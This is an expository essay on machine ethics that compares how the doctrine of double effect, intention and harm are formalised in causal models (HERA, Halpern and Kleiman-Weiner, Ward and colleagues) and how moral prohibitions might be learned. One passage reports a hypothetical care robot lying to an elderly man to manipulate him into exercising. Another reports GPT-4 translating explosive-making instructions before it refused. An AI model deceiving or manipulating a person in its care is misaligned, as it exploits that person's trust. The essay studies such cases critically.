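*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) uses equations in place of statements about events. HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") is a software library for judging actions by several moral principles, including utilitarianism and double effect. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Part II* lists versions in Python and Prolog. For each situation, the programmer lists the possible actions and their consequences, and writes an equation for each consequence. The programmer also scores how good or bad each action and consequence is, and states what the agent intends by each action.

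HERA's version of double effect includes the condition that no bad consequence may be a means to a good one. One thing is a means to another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The easiest way to see how a program checks this is to write out Footbridge, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

body on track = push

trolley stopped = body on track

man dies = body on track

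five die = 1 − trolley stopped

The program can now calculate what would happen if the agent did nothing, if the agent pushed, and if the agent pushed but the body never reached the track. For the last case, it ignores the first equation, sets "body on track" to 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged.

| | Push | Body on track | Trolley stopped | Man dies | Five die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
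| Agent does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent pushes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent pushes, body held off the track | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row the five die, so they survive the push only because the man's body is on the track. If the programmer has marked a body in the trolley's path as bad, the condition blocks the push. Marking only the man's death as bad would not be enough, because in these equations his body, not his death, stops the trolley.

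For Switch, the equations are:

man struck = turn

man dies = man struck

five die = 1 − turn

If the agent turns the trolley (turn = 1) and the program holds "man struck" at 0, "five die" is still 0. The five live whether or not the trolley hits the man, so the same condition permits the agent to turn the trolley.

The examples Lindner and colleagues used in 2017 included Switch, a sinking boat and a lying robot, but not Footbridge. In the lying example, a care robot tells an elderly man that it will be sent to the junkyard unless he exercises more. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. The programmer scored the false belief at −1 and good health at +5. The condition that blocks the push in the worked example also blocks the lie, because the man would have stayed unhealthy without the false belief. This is good evidence that the condition is general, since it mentions neither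 lying nor violence.

HERA's verdict on the boat case is less reassuring. It permits the crew to save three passengers by throwing the heaviest person overboard, because the boat stays afloat whether or not he drowns. The act is easier to accept because he would have died anyway if the boat had sunk, but the condition on means would be satisfied even if he would otherwise have lived. The condition would therefore also permit pushing the passenger overboard in the speedboat story of Greene and colleagues, an act that people condemned.

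*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended this approach from single actions to plans and coded both Switch and Footbridge. It gave pulling the lever a moral value of 0 and pushing a value of −1. A rule against intrinsically bad actions then permits the first and forbids the second, but only because someone had already decided that pushing is bad. With the same value for pushing, that rule would forbid the shove in Rescue Push. The paper also tested a rule based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may neither cause harm nor allow it through inaction. This rule forbids every option in both Switch and Footbridge, including doing nothing.

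### Working out what the agent intends

HERA requires the programmer to state the agent's intentions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, derive them from a causal model and the agent's preferences. Their idea is that if an agent acts for the sake of some result, guaranteeing the result would take away the reason to act. When there are two options, *a* and *b*, and the outcomes are certain, an agent who does *a* intends to affect X if

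u(a) ≤ u(b, X ← xₐ)

Here u is how much the agent values an outcome, and xₐ is the value X takes when the agent does *a*. The arrow means the model sets X to that value, whatever the equations would otherwise give. In words, *b* would be at least as good as *a* if X were going to turn out the same way whichever the agent did.

To apply this to Footbridge, suppose the agent counts each death as −1 and the effort of acting as −0.1. Pushing is then worth −1.1 and doing nothing is worth −5. Now suppose the agent does nothing, but "body on track" is set to 1 anyway. The trolley stops, the man dies and the five live, which is worth −1. This is better than −1.1, so the agent would no longer have a reason to push. The agent therefore intends to affect whether the body is on the track.

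In Switch, turning the trolley also has a value of −1.1. If the agent does nothing and the model sets "man struck" to 1, all six people die, which gives −6. The agent would still prefer to turn the trolley, so hitting the man is not part of the agent's aim. The calculation distinguishes the cases using preferences that someone has to supply, but it doesn't require a list of the agent's intentions.

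The full definition averages over the possibilities the agent considers, weighted by their probability. It also allows X to be a group of variables, as long as the group is no larger than necessary. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need groups for agents with several aims. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill two people, and he would plant it to kill either one alone. If only one death is guaranteed in the model, he still has a reason to plant the bomb, so both must be guaranteed to remove that reason.

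The result can also depend on which alternative the model compares the act with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, and turns down one that pays the same and pleases his parents. If the model compares taking the job with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it compares the two jobs, he intends only to impress her. This matters little on the footbridge, where the alternative is to do nothing, but a robot usually has many alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also show that the choice of variables can change what the agent counts as intending, for example when a model treats a collision and a death as one variable.

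Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a more serious fault. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intending to affect something and, separately, intending a particular outcome. An agent can meet the second definition for an outcome it can't influence. Ward and colleagues imagine a video-recommending program that scores points when people keep watching. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which gives the program its best possible score. The definition therefore counts this outcome as intended, although the program can't make anyone fall asleep. Ward and colleagues' own definition counts an outcome as intended only if the agent's decision causes it in the agent's model of the world.

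Ward and colleagues also offer a test for systems that learn from data, whose goals nobody wrote down. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system behaves differently. They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent did intend to get the coin.

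An engineer could do something similar with a robot in a simulated Footbridge. If the simulation put the man on the track without the robot's help, and the robot then left him alone, its plan probably included having him there. In Switch, the engineer would have something else hit the man on the side track. If the robot still turned the trolley, it would not have been relying on the collision.

The test can give wrong results with language models. Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Since GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, a naive reading of the test implies that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more plausible explanation is that the extra sentence made the danger more obvious. To guarantee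 an outcome in a conversation, the tester has to mention it, and mentioning it can change the answer for other reasons.

### What still has to be typed in

The condition on means carries over from one subject to another, as HERA's lying robot shows. The description it works on doesn't. Here is where each approach gets the rest of what it needs:

| Approach | Causal links | What counts as bad | What the agent intends |
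|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective logic | New rules for each case | Deaths, and the label "intentional killing" | Same label |
| Event calculus (2015) | One set of rules for both cases | Loss of a right on the programmer's list | No separate entry |
| Deontic cognitive event calculus | Shared rules, plus facts for each case | A number for each death | Follows from a duty the programmer states |
| HERA (2017) | New equations for each case | A number for each consequence | A list for each action |
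| Derived intention (2018) | New equations for each case | The agent's preferences | Follows from the preferences |
| Behavioural test (2024) | The tester's model of the environment | Nothing | Follows from changes in behaviour |

Specifying the causal links takes the most work. According to *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), which adds a Kantian principle to HERA, a user must create the causal model before the software can check a principle against it. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that a HERA agent cannot revise the model when it meets new information or a new environment. A robot could therefore judge the push correctly in the bridge model but have no model to use when it came across the woman on the ladder.

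Even obvious causal links have to be written into the model. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes Juno, a re-implementation of HERA, in a smart home where a fire has broken out and there is no daylight. Before the program can determine whether double effect permits it to turn on the lights, someone has to write that if the lights are turned on, they will be on. This is manageable for one house and one fire, but a robot in a railway station would need links for everything that can fall, roll, block a door or hold a person up, all written before anything went wrong.

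Berreby and colleagues reduced this work by describing kinds of event rather than whole stories. Once the programmer has described what a crash does, the program can apply that description to any person on any section of track. A physics engine, like the one Sosa and colleagues used for the fireball scenes, could supply more causal links of this kind, but not those that depend on people's beliefs, such as the link from the robot's lie to the man's exercise.

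Researchers have also tried to define harm so that nobody has to label it case by case. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern say roughly that an act harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for that person than a default. In *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), Richens and colleagues compare the outcome with what would have happened under a default action. If the default is to do nothing, this comparison is the same as H in the directness rule, so the push in Footbridge counts as harm and the shove in Rescue Push does not.

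Someone still has to choose the default and say how good each outcome is for the person. Suppose a nurse doesn't give a patient a drug and the patient gets worse. The nurse has done no harm if the default is doing nothing, but has harmed the patient if the default is what nurses are supposed to do. The programmer no longer has to label each outcome as a harm or not, but has to say what people can normally expect.

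The problem remains with a different moral concept. HERA's Kantian principle concerns whether an agent treats people merely as means, and applying it requires knowing whom the action affects. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) criticises this notion of being affected as informal and subjective. Its own logic instead formalises Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. That logic uses causal laws that allow exceptions, and somebody has to state those laws too.

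A language model might be able to write the description from an ordinary story. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, has language models apply rules directly instead. One of its prompts tells the footbridge story in plain English and ranks a ban on "direct physical harm to humans" above minimising the number of people harmed. The model returns an action and a justification. The tester has no equations to inspect, so if the model classifies Trapdoor as indirect harm, the tester can't trace the step where that happened.

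An engineer could instead have the language model write equations like those in the worked example and use a solver to reach the verdict. A person could then read and correct the equations. But the language model would still choose the variables, and the wording could bias it. Given the early version of Loop that called the man a heavy object, the model might write an equation for an object that stops a trolley and leave out the man, and the solver would then detect no problem with the plan.

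## Whether the man's death is itself the means

A rule based on a causal model that includes the man can still permit the push. The pusher needs a heavy body on the track but doesn't need the man to die. If he survived with a few bruises, the five would be just as safe. On a strict reading of "means", his death is therefore a side effect, like the one person's death in Switch, and the doctrine of double effect no longer explains Footbridge. The obvious reply is that being hit by a trolley and being killed are too close for anyone to intend only the first. Philosophers call the difficulty of defining "too close" the closeness problem.

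### The potholer and the bomber

Foot noticed the difficulty in the same article that introduced the tram. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote her example of a fat man who gets stuck in the mouth of a cave while leading a party of potholers out. Flood water is rising behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. Foot imagined them pleading that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought anyone who believed in double effect would reject this plea but would have trouble saying where to draw the line.

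The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised the same problem about war. Defenders of double effect often contrast a bomber who attacks a military target, foreseeing that nearby civilians will die, with a terror bomber who kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. Bennett pointed out that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, adds that the plan would work just as well if the civilians were all hiding in deep shelters without their government's knowledge.

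*Plans and their Accomplishment* answers that the bomber has chosen to make people seem dead by killing them. Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, agrees that this defeats the bomber's first excuse. If the bombs had miraculously just stunned everyone, that would show that the bomber could have succeeded in another way, but he had no stun bombs and he dropped lethal ones. Fitzpatrick also sees that the bomber has a better excuse. He can say that he intends the bombs to hit people hard enough to leave them looking dead, and that their deaths are a further effect.

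The answer doesn't work against the potholers or the pusher, because the man's death isn't what clears the exit or stops the trolley. If the pushed man had a fatal heart attack on the way down, his body would stop the trolley just as well.

### One variable or two

The formal definitions of intention have the same problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, and later Ward and colleagues, ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act if a result were guaranteed anyway. As before, each death is worth −1 and the effort of acting −0.1, so pushing is worth −1.1. The table shows what doing nothing is worth when the model guarantees a particular result.

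| Result the model guarantees | Doing nothing | Pushing | Does the pusher intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Man dies", where "body on track" is a separate variable | −6 | −1.1 | No |
| "Body on track", where "man dies" is a separate variable | −1 | −1.1 | Yes |
| "Man killed on the track", as a single variable | −1 | −1.1 | Yes |

In the first row, the man dies but nothing stops the trolley, so all six die and the agent still has reason to push. His death therefore counts as unintended. In the last row, the model cannot represent the man dying without stopping the trolley, or stopping it and surviving. Guaranteeing his death also guarantees the rescue, so the death counts as intended, even though the bridge case is the same in both models.

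Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found this in Loop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him, but if one variable covers both, the agent intends his death. They suggest that the single variable suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. Applied to a robot, this has the awkward consequence that the better its model of the world, the fewer deaths it will count as intended, because a robot with a good physics simulator can represent a man surviving almost anything.

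Ward and colleagues' requirement that the agent's decision cause the outcome doesn't help here, since the push does cause the death. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of causal arrows runs from the decision, through the outcome, to something the agent cares about. The man's death meets that condition because the agent would prefer him to live. The answer therefore depends on the calculation in the table, which gives the same result under their definition.

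The law has a broader notion, indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. Ward and colleagues give the example of someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it, and so indirectly intends murder. They chose to define only direct intent. If indirect intent were added, the pusher would count as intending a death, but so would the person at the switch, who is equally sure that a man will die.

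A programmer who separates the collision from the death can also separate the man from his mass. Strictly, stopping the trolley requires only a large mass in its way, and the mass happens to be a man. If the model has one variable for "mass on track" and another for "man struck", the man's being struck becomes a side effect too. McMahan calls this the narrow conception of a means, on which agents intend only what they think is minimally necessary, under the description they have in mind. It is also a problem for Mikhail's grammar, because his verdict on Footbridge depends on the collision being intended.

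Programmers may also choose their variables to suit a verdict already reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes research by Knobe in which people were readier to call a result intentional when they disapproved of it. The article gives its own example of an agent who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Someone might say that this agent intended the workman's death, but that a bystander who turned the trolley to save five people did not. Yet the death plays the same part in both plans. A programmer who thinks the push is wrong could easily merge the variables in Footbridge and keep them separate in Switch.

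### What makes a harm too close

Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the closeness problem. Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, argues that they have exaggerated the difficulty and that double effect needs no criterion of closeness. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the problem is a dilemma nobody has solved.

Fitzpatrick's criterion is that a means is too close to a harm when it constitutes the harm rather than causing it. The dynamite causes the fat man to be blown to bits, but his being blown to bits is his being killed, not a cause of it. Turning a trolley and the death of someone further down the line are two different events, so the first only causes the second. Fitzpatrick compares events, not the agent's acts. Turning the trolley and killing the man may be one act under two descriptions, and a test that compared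 acts would make turning the trolley in Switch impermissible.

If the trolley crushes the man in Footbridge to death, the crushing constitutes his being killed, and the pusher intends it. But the man might instead die in hospital the next day. Fitzpatrick discusses a woman who cuts an attacker with a knife to get away, foreseeing that he will later bleed to death. He holds that she intends the cut and not the death, since a cut on Monday and a death on Tuesday are separate events. By the same reasoning, the pusher would not intend a death the next day, and it would be strange if whether it was permissible to push someone depended on how long he took to die. But the pusher would still intend a crushing injury, so a rule that covered grave injuries as well as deaths would avoid this result.

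It is harder to see how a program could recognise constitution. A limit on the time between the two events wouldn't work. When a surgeon removes a cancerous uterus from a pregnant woman, the fetus dies almost immediately, yet Fitzpatrick classes the removal as a cause of the death because the uterus and the fetus are different objects. He gives no necessary and sufficient conditions, and thinks any would be artificially precise. He argues that unclear cases don't undermine the distinction, just as dusk doesn't undermine the difference between day and night. That is reasonable for a philosopher, but without such conditions the programmer would have to mark by hand which variables in the model constitute which.

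### From intending harm to involving a person

Warren Quinn's repair, in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), is to ask whether the agent intends to serve a purpose by involving people in something that harms them, rather than whether the agent intends the harm. Quinn calls such involvement direct agency and thinks it takes more to justify than other ways of doing equal harm, because the agent presumes that the victims are available for the agent's purposes. Footbridge is a case of direct agency because the pusher involves the man in a collision that both saves the five and kills him. This is true however many variables the model has for his body and his death.

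The definition covers too much. McMahan points out that a court that summons someone for jury duty involves her in its plans and restricts her liberty. Quinn was aware of such cases, and limited his principle to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the intention behind them. McMahan objects to this limit with an example in which an heir asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, at a one-in-a-million risk of being killed by lightning. McMahan thinks it is decisive whether the heir wants the windows closed or is hoping for the lightning, but Quinn's principle ignores this because the request violates no right. The limit would also require a machine to have a theory of rights before it could apply the rule, much as a rule against "violence" would require a way to tell which force is wrongful.

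Fischer and colleagues object that Quinn's definition depends too much on how things turn out. Suppose you want a bomb moved away from some valuable books in a library, so you send Mary to fetch the box it is in without telling her what the box contains. The bomb kills her as she carries it off. Now suppose you ask her to put the books in a steel case, foreseeing that the bomb will probably kill her while she is near it. She forgets, carries off the bomb instead and dies. In the second story, what you planned for Mary never happened, so it can't have killed her, and by Quinn's definition you are not guilty of direct agency. Yet her mistake hardly makes your conduct easier to justify. A machine that assesses its plans before acting avoids this problem, because its assessment doesn't depend on what Mary ends up doing.

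McMahan's own version keeps Quinn's emphasis on involvement but is not limited to rights. It applies when an agent intends some effect on a person and believes that this effect will be enough, in the circumstances, to cause significant harm or a high probability of it. The agent need not intend the harm. This version distinguishes the two heirs, although they make the same request and expose the uncle to the same risk. The greedy heir intends the uncle to be struck by lightning, which would probably kill him, while the other intends only that he go outside, which almost certainly won't kill him.

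The jury summons still counts as direct agency on this version, so McMahan has to add conditions that cancel the objection, such as the victim's consent, duty or guilt. He also gives up a distinction that followers of Aquinas defend. They think someone who fires a flame-thrower at an attacker can foresee the attacker's death but intend only to stop him. On McMahan's version, firing it is direct agency whether or not the shooter intends the death, and the attacker's guilt excuses it.

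A case that Fitzpatrick adapts from David Lewis is a problem for Quinn and apparently for McMahan. A bomber plans to destroy an evacuated city because the enemy government, watching from a distance, will think it is full of people. At the last minute he learns that the inhabitants have returned, and he bombs it anyway. His plan doesn't require anything to happen to them, so killing them isn't direct agency in Quinn's sense. Fitzpatrick can condemn the bombing as an intended killing, since destroying a city constitutes destroying the people in it.

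### A little extra track

All these repairs assume that it matters whether a plan needs the victim. Thomson used Loop to deny this. At the time, she thought the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley. Loop differs from Switch only by an extra stretch of track, and she could not believe that this makes a major moral difference. But the plan in Loop needs the man's body, so if turning the trolley is still permissible there, needing a body can't be what makes the push in Footbridge wrong.

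A defender of double effect can reply that a small physical difference may change a great deal. In one version of Foot's cave story, the fat man's head is inside the cave, and he will drown with the others if they do nothing. In the other, his head is outside, and rescuers will eventually free him. A couple of feet therefore determine whether the dynamite deprives him of a few minutes of life or all the rest of it. Similarly, the extra track affects what would happen if the man weren't there. This shows that the track could matter morally, but it doesn't persuade anyone who finds turning the trolley equally acceptable with or without it.

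Kamm agrees with Thomson about Loop but wants to keep a principle against using people. Her doctrine of triple effect, which Pereira and Saptawijaya programmed, depends on the difference between "in order to" and "because". In her example, a host wants everyone to have fun at a party but wouldn't hold it if that meant cleaning up alone. The guests will feel indebted and help, so the host gives the party *because* they will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel that way. In Loop, the agent turns the trolley to stop it running straight into the five. This creates a new danger, since the trolley can now reach them from the other side, but the man's body happens to block it.

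Two tests on a causal model come close to Kamm's distinction. The first is whether the plan would fail if the collision didn't happen. The second is whether the agent would lose the reason to act if the collision were guaranteed anyway. In Footbridge, the answer to both is yes, so the agent pushes in order to cause the collision. If only the first answer is yes, the agent acts because the collision will happen, not in order to cause it.

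Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model of Loop has the trolley stop whenever it hits the man, so guaranteeing the collision saves the five and the answers are yes and yes. The result changes if the equations keep the two routes apart, as Greene's account does:

trolley arrives directly = 1 − turn

man hit = turn

trolley arrives by the loop = turn × (1 − man hit)

The five live only if the trolley reaches them by neither route. If the model sets "man hit" to 1 but nobody turns the trolley, it reaches them directly and all six people die, which is worth −6. Turning it is worth −1.1, so the agent still has a reason to turn it, and Kamm's verdict follows.

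Critics can object that nobody would turn a trolley away from five people if it were going to come back and kill them a few seconds later, so an agent who wants them to live has to aim at the whole sequence, including the collision. That seems to describe what most people would be thinking, but the equations can't settle it. Both models correctly predict who lives and who dies for every choice the agent really has. They differ only in an imaginary case where something strikes the man on the loop even though nobody has turned the trolley.

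### A version for a program

McMahan's version is the easiest to code, because a causal model already contains most of what it needs. The machine first uses the guarantee test to find the effects on people that its plan intends. For each such effect X, it then follows the equations forward to see what happens to that person, and objects to the plan if

P(grave harm given X) − P(grave harm if the agent does nothing) > t

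where P is a probability and t is a threshold that someone has to choose. In Footbridge, X is the man's being on the track, and the difference is 1 − 0 = 1. The second term is an addition to McMahan's definition, and takes care of Rescue Push. If the shove has a 30% chance of injuring the man gravely and the trolley would certainly have killed him, the difference is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7.

Using separate variables for the man's death and his body's being on the track no longer makes the push permissible, because the death follows from the body's being there either way. The push is also forbidden if the model calls the obstacle a "mass", as long as the model also records that the push moves a man. The rule fails to apply only if the model never describes him as a person.

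The verdicts below follow from the wording of each rule. A verdict of "objects" means the act needs special justification, since neither Quinn nor McMahan treats direct agency as always wrong.

| Case | Death must be intended, two variables | Fitzpatrick | Quinn | Coded version of McMahan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Footbridge | Allows | Objects | Objects | Objects |
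| Trapdoor | Allows | Objects | Objects | Objects |
| Loop | Allows | Depends on the equations | Depends on the equations | Depends on the equations |
| Collide | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Rescue Push | Allows | Allows | Depends on the man's rights | Allows |

The coded version also handles two cases that earlier programs got wrong. In the speedboat story, the agent needs the passenger out of the boat, and in the deliberate shove, Joe needs the man off the narrow footbridge. Both effects are intended and will probably kill the person, so the rule prohibits both acts, which people also objected to. To recognize the shove as intended, the machine has to compare Joe's whole plan with the same plan minus the shove. If it compares the plan only with doing nothing, it misclassifies the shove as a side effect. Doing nothing wouldn't save the five even if the man were guaranteed to be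 off the bridge, because nobody would reach the switch.

A programmer could handle Loop by always using the most detailed equations available. The rule then gives the majority's verdict in Loop, and its verdict in Footbridge doesn't change, because it traces the harm forward from whatever the agent intends. More detail doesn't help with the sensor case, where a collision with a man cuts the power to the trolleys. The collision saves the five however finely the model divides events, so the rule forbids an act that most people accept.

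## Learning the prohibition from examples

Someone still has to give the coded version of McMahan's rule its equations, a list of who counts as a person, and a threshold. People refuse to push the man without any of these, and most can't state the rule they follow. If they learned to refuse from experience, a machine might learn the same way, and nobody would have to write the rule down.

### A value stored on the act

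In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, the psychologist Cushman (2013) explains the refusal with a distinction from machine learning. A model-based learner builds a causal model of its surroundings, uses it to predict where each action would lead, and picks the action with the best result. A model-free learner just stores one number for each action in each kind of situation, based on how well that action has turned out before. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, independently matched the same two kinds of learning to the two sides of moral dilemmas.

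The model-free learner corrects its number after each experience:

new value = old value + learning rate × (what happened − old value)

Suppose a small child pushes other children, and each time the crying and scolding are worth −10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of pushing goes from 0 to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75. Flipping switches has never led to anything bad, so its value stays at 0. Meanwhile the model-based side counts deaths at −1 each and finds that acting is better by 4 in both Switch and Footbridge. Cushman gives no formula for combining the two sides, but simple addition illustrates the idea:

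| | Gain from the outcome | Stored value of the act | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Footbridge | +4 | −8.75 | −4.75 |
| Footbridge with ten people to save | +9 | −8.75 | +0.25 |

Learning that this particular push will save five people doesn't change the −8.75, which is based only on past experience. Cushman compares this to an experiment in which researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then feed it until it wants no more. When they put the rat back in the apparatus, it sometimes keeps pressing the lever because the value has become attached to the pressing itself.

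Most people have pushed someone, even if not off a bridge, and can learn from what happened. For acts that people have never performed, such as shooting, Cushman cites evidence that they can learn by watching others or being told what happens. Empathy makes a victim's distress unpleasant to see, so acts that usually cause distress come to feel bad. Psychopaths react weakly to signs of distress and also have trouble learning to avoid acts that turn out badly, as one would expect from this account.

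The learner stores a value for each action in a particular situation. Swinging a hammer has led to good results when the target was a nail and bad results when it was a shin. A learner that stored a single value for "push" would avoid pushing in Rescue Push as well.

Cushman also has an explanation for why harm as a means seems worse than harm as a side effect. The brain can treat choosing a subgoal as an action with its own history of outcomes. The plan in Footbridge includes the subgoal "harm a person", which has usually ended badly, while the plan in Switch includes only "divert a train". This would explain why people object to Trapdoor at all, even though nobody pushes the man. But it assumes that the planner describes the subgoal as harming someone. If the planner describes it as "put something heavy on the track", the subgoal has no bad history, so the closeness problem arises for the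 learner too.

### Pretending to hurt someone

Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder* (2012), used mock violence to test whether an act can be aversive when its outcome is harmless. One group hit the fake leg and the baby doll, struck a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun in a research assistant's face and drew a rubber knife across his throat. A second group watched these attacks, and a third made nonviolent movements.

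The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which rises when blood vessels narrow, as a sign of an aversive reaction. The table shows the average change from each person's resting level.

| | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed mock violence | +75 | +47 |
| Watched mock violence | +34 | +10 |
| Performed harmless movements | +29 | −28 |

People who performed the acts reacted more strongly than those who watched, even while waiting to carry out the first one. An imagined injury should have affected both groups equally, so it doesn't explain the difference. Yet when asked how they felt, the two groups reported about the same amount of negative emotion. The study also lost nearly a third of its 108 participants because of unusable readings.

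The connection with moral judgement is weaker. Across all three groups, people with stronger reactions were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several (a correlation of −0.32), but the correlation was clearest among the watchers and not statistically significant among the performers. In a companion study, reactions to a stressful arithmetic task predicted judgements about a lifeboat dilemma almost equally well (−0.31). Both results could reflect how strongly a person reacts to stress in general.

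Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) used a questionnaire to separate aversion to violent acts from aversion to injuries. As Cushman describes their work, they asked people how upset they would be by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife (a violent act without an injury) or by seeing a footballer break a leg (an injury without a violent act). Aversion to the acts strongly predicted disapproval of sacrificing one person for several, even when two years separated the questionnaire and the dilemmas. Aversion to the injuries predicted it weakly or not at all.

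None of this establishes that people *learned* the aversion. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (2020) provides more direct evidence by measuring how people learn when their choices can harm someone else. People who more firmly rejected harming one person to help several tended to rely more on model-free learning (a correlation of 0.37). However, this was an exploratory analysis of 36 people, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.62. Cushman proposed a sharper test that asks whether people think it worse to push someone with the hands than with the buttocks. The force is the same, but only pushing with the hands is a typical way to hurt somebody.

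### Inferring a rule from a few violations

The philosopher Shaun Nichols doubts that people learn moral rules by reinforcement. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, quotes him as saying that it would take "a sadistic parent" to use reinforcement when they could simply tell the child the rule. But parents don't say how far the rule extends, so a child who hears "don't hurt people" has to work out whether it also covers letting people get hurt, or hurting them as a side effect.

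Nichols's answer is the size principle. If two hypotheses fit the evidence and one covers only part of what the other covers, the smaller one is more probable. May illustrates it with dice. Suppose a friend picks either a six-sided or a ten-sided die and rolls it 12 times without getting more than six. Either die could have produced those rolls, but they are (10/6)¹², or about 459, times as likely with the six-sided one.

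Now suppose a child can think of ten ways to hurt someone and ten ways to let someone get hurt. A narrow rule forbids only the first ten, and a broad rule forbids all twenty. If adults pick their examples at random from whatever the rule forbids, then for *n* examples

P(examples given the rule) = (1 ÷ number of cases the rule covers)ⁿ

One example of hurting someone is twice as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one (1/10 against 1/20). Three examples together are 8 times as probable, and five are 32 times as probable. A child who began with no preference between the rules would be 89% confident of the narrow one after three examples. But if an adult scolds someone even once for letting a person get hurt, only the broad rule fits.

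Nichols explains the distinction between means and side effects in the same way. Someone might make a classmate cry intentionally, to create a diversion, or as a side effect of setting off the fire alarm. If a child sees adults object only to the first kind of case, the size principle favours a rule against intended harm. That rule would permit Switch and, if the closeness problem can be solved, forbid Footbridge.

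The calculation depends on how adults choose their examples. If they mention acts more often only because acts are easier to notice, the child can learn little about the rule from the lack of examples of letting harm happen.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues tested the idea in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) by having participants learn rules from sample violations. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), people who saw only examples of someone causing a bad result extended the rule to other ways of causing it, but not to failures to prevent it. People needed examples of such failures to learn that the rule covered those too.

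Ayars and Nichols (2017) point out in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants inferred the narrow rule from just one example. That is faster than the size principle alone would suggest, since in the calculation above one example makes the narrow rule only twice as likely. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have noticed that most rules concern acts, and so expect a new rule to do the same. If a learner starts 80% sure of this, one example raises the figure to 89%. A learner who started at 50% would need three examples to get there.

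However, people don't always favour the narrower rule. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults and 120 children members of one of two unfamiliar groups breaking a new rule, and asked whether the rule also applied to the other group. Adults and children aged seven and eight adjusted their answers to the statistical evidence, but five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone. Overall, participants chose the broader rule more often than an unbiased Bayesian model predicts.

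The size principle also makes it harder to learn a general rule instead of a list of forbidden acts. If every example involves a man on a bridge, "don't push men off bridges" covers fewer cases than any general rule and is therefore more probable. Examples with platforms and ladders would rule out this narrow rule. Without them, the learner avoids it only by never considering it or by giving it a low probability from the start. What the learner concludes therefore depends heavily on the concepts it starts with, just as a written rule depends on the variables the programmer chooses.

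Those who think people are born with a moral grammar can add that children learn excuses and justifications, such as honest mistake and self-defence, as well as prohibitions. A choice between a narrow and a broad rule doesn't account for these. May's reservation is that many everyday wrongs, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, are omissions or side effects, so a theory of moral learning has to explain broad rules as well as narrow ones.

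*Learning social rules* accepts that this way of learning is rational for arbitrary rules but objects to it for moral ones. Someone who understands a rule can ask what it is for and then extend it or close a loophole, which someone who has only inferred its boundaries from examples can't do. People can learn rules that have no purpose, though. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), participants learned arbitrary moral rules within 30 trials and went on using them after the feedback stopped.

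### How far learned intuitions can be trusted

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks Cushman underestimates both rats and people. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) describes brain recordings from rats that have explored a maze. While a rat rests, its brain replays routes through the maze and constructs short cuts it has never taken. When the rat approaches a junction, its brain activity represents each path ahead in turn. Railton argues that people likewise build models of causes, of other people and of what is good or bad for them, and that moral intuitions draw on these models. An intuition could then contain a good deal of knowledge that the person can't put into words.

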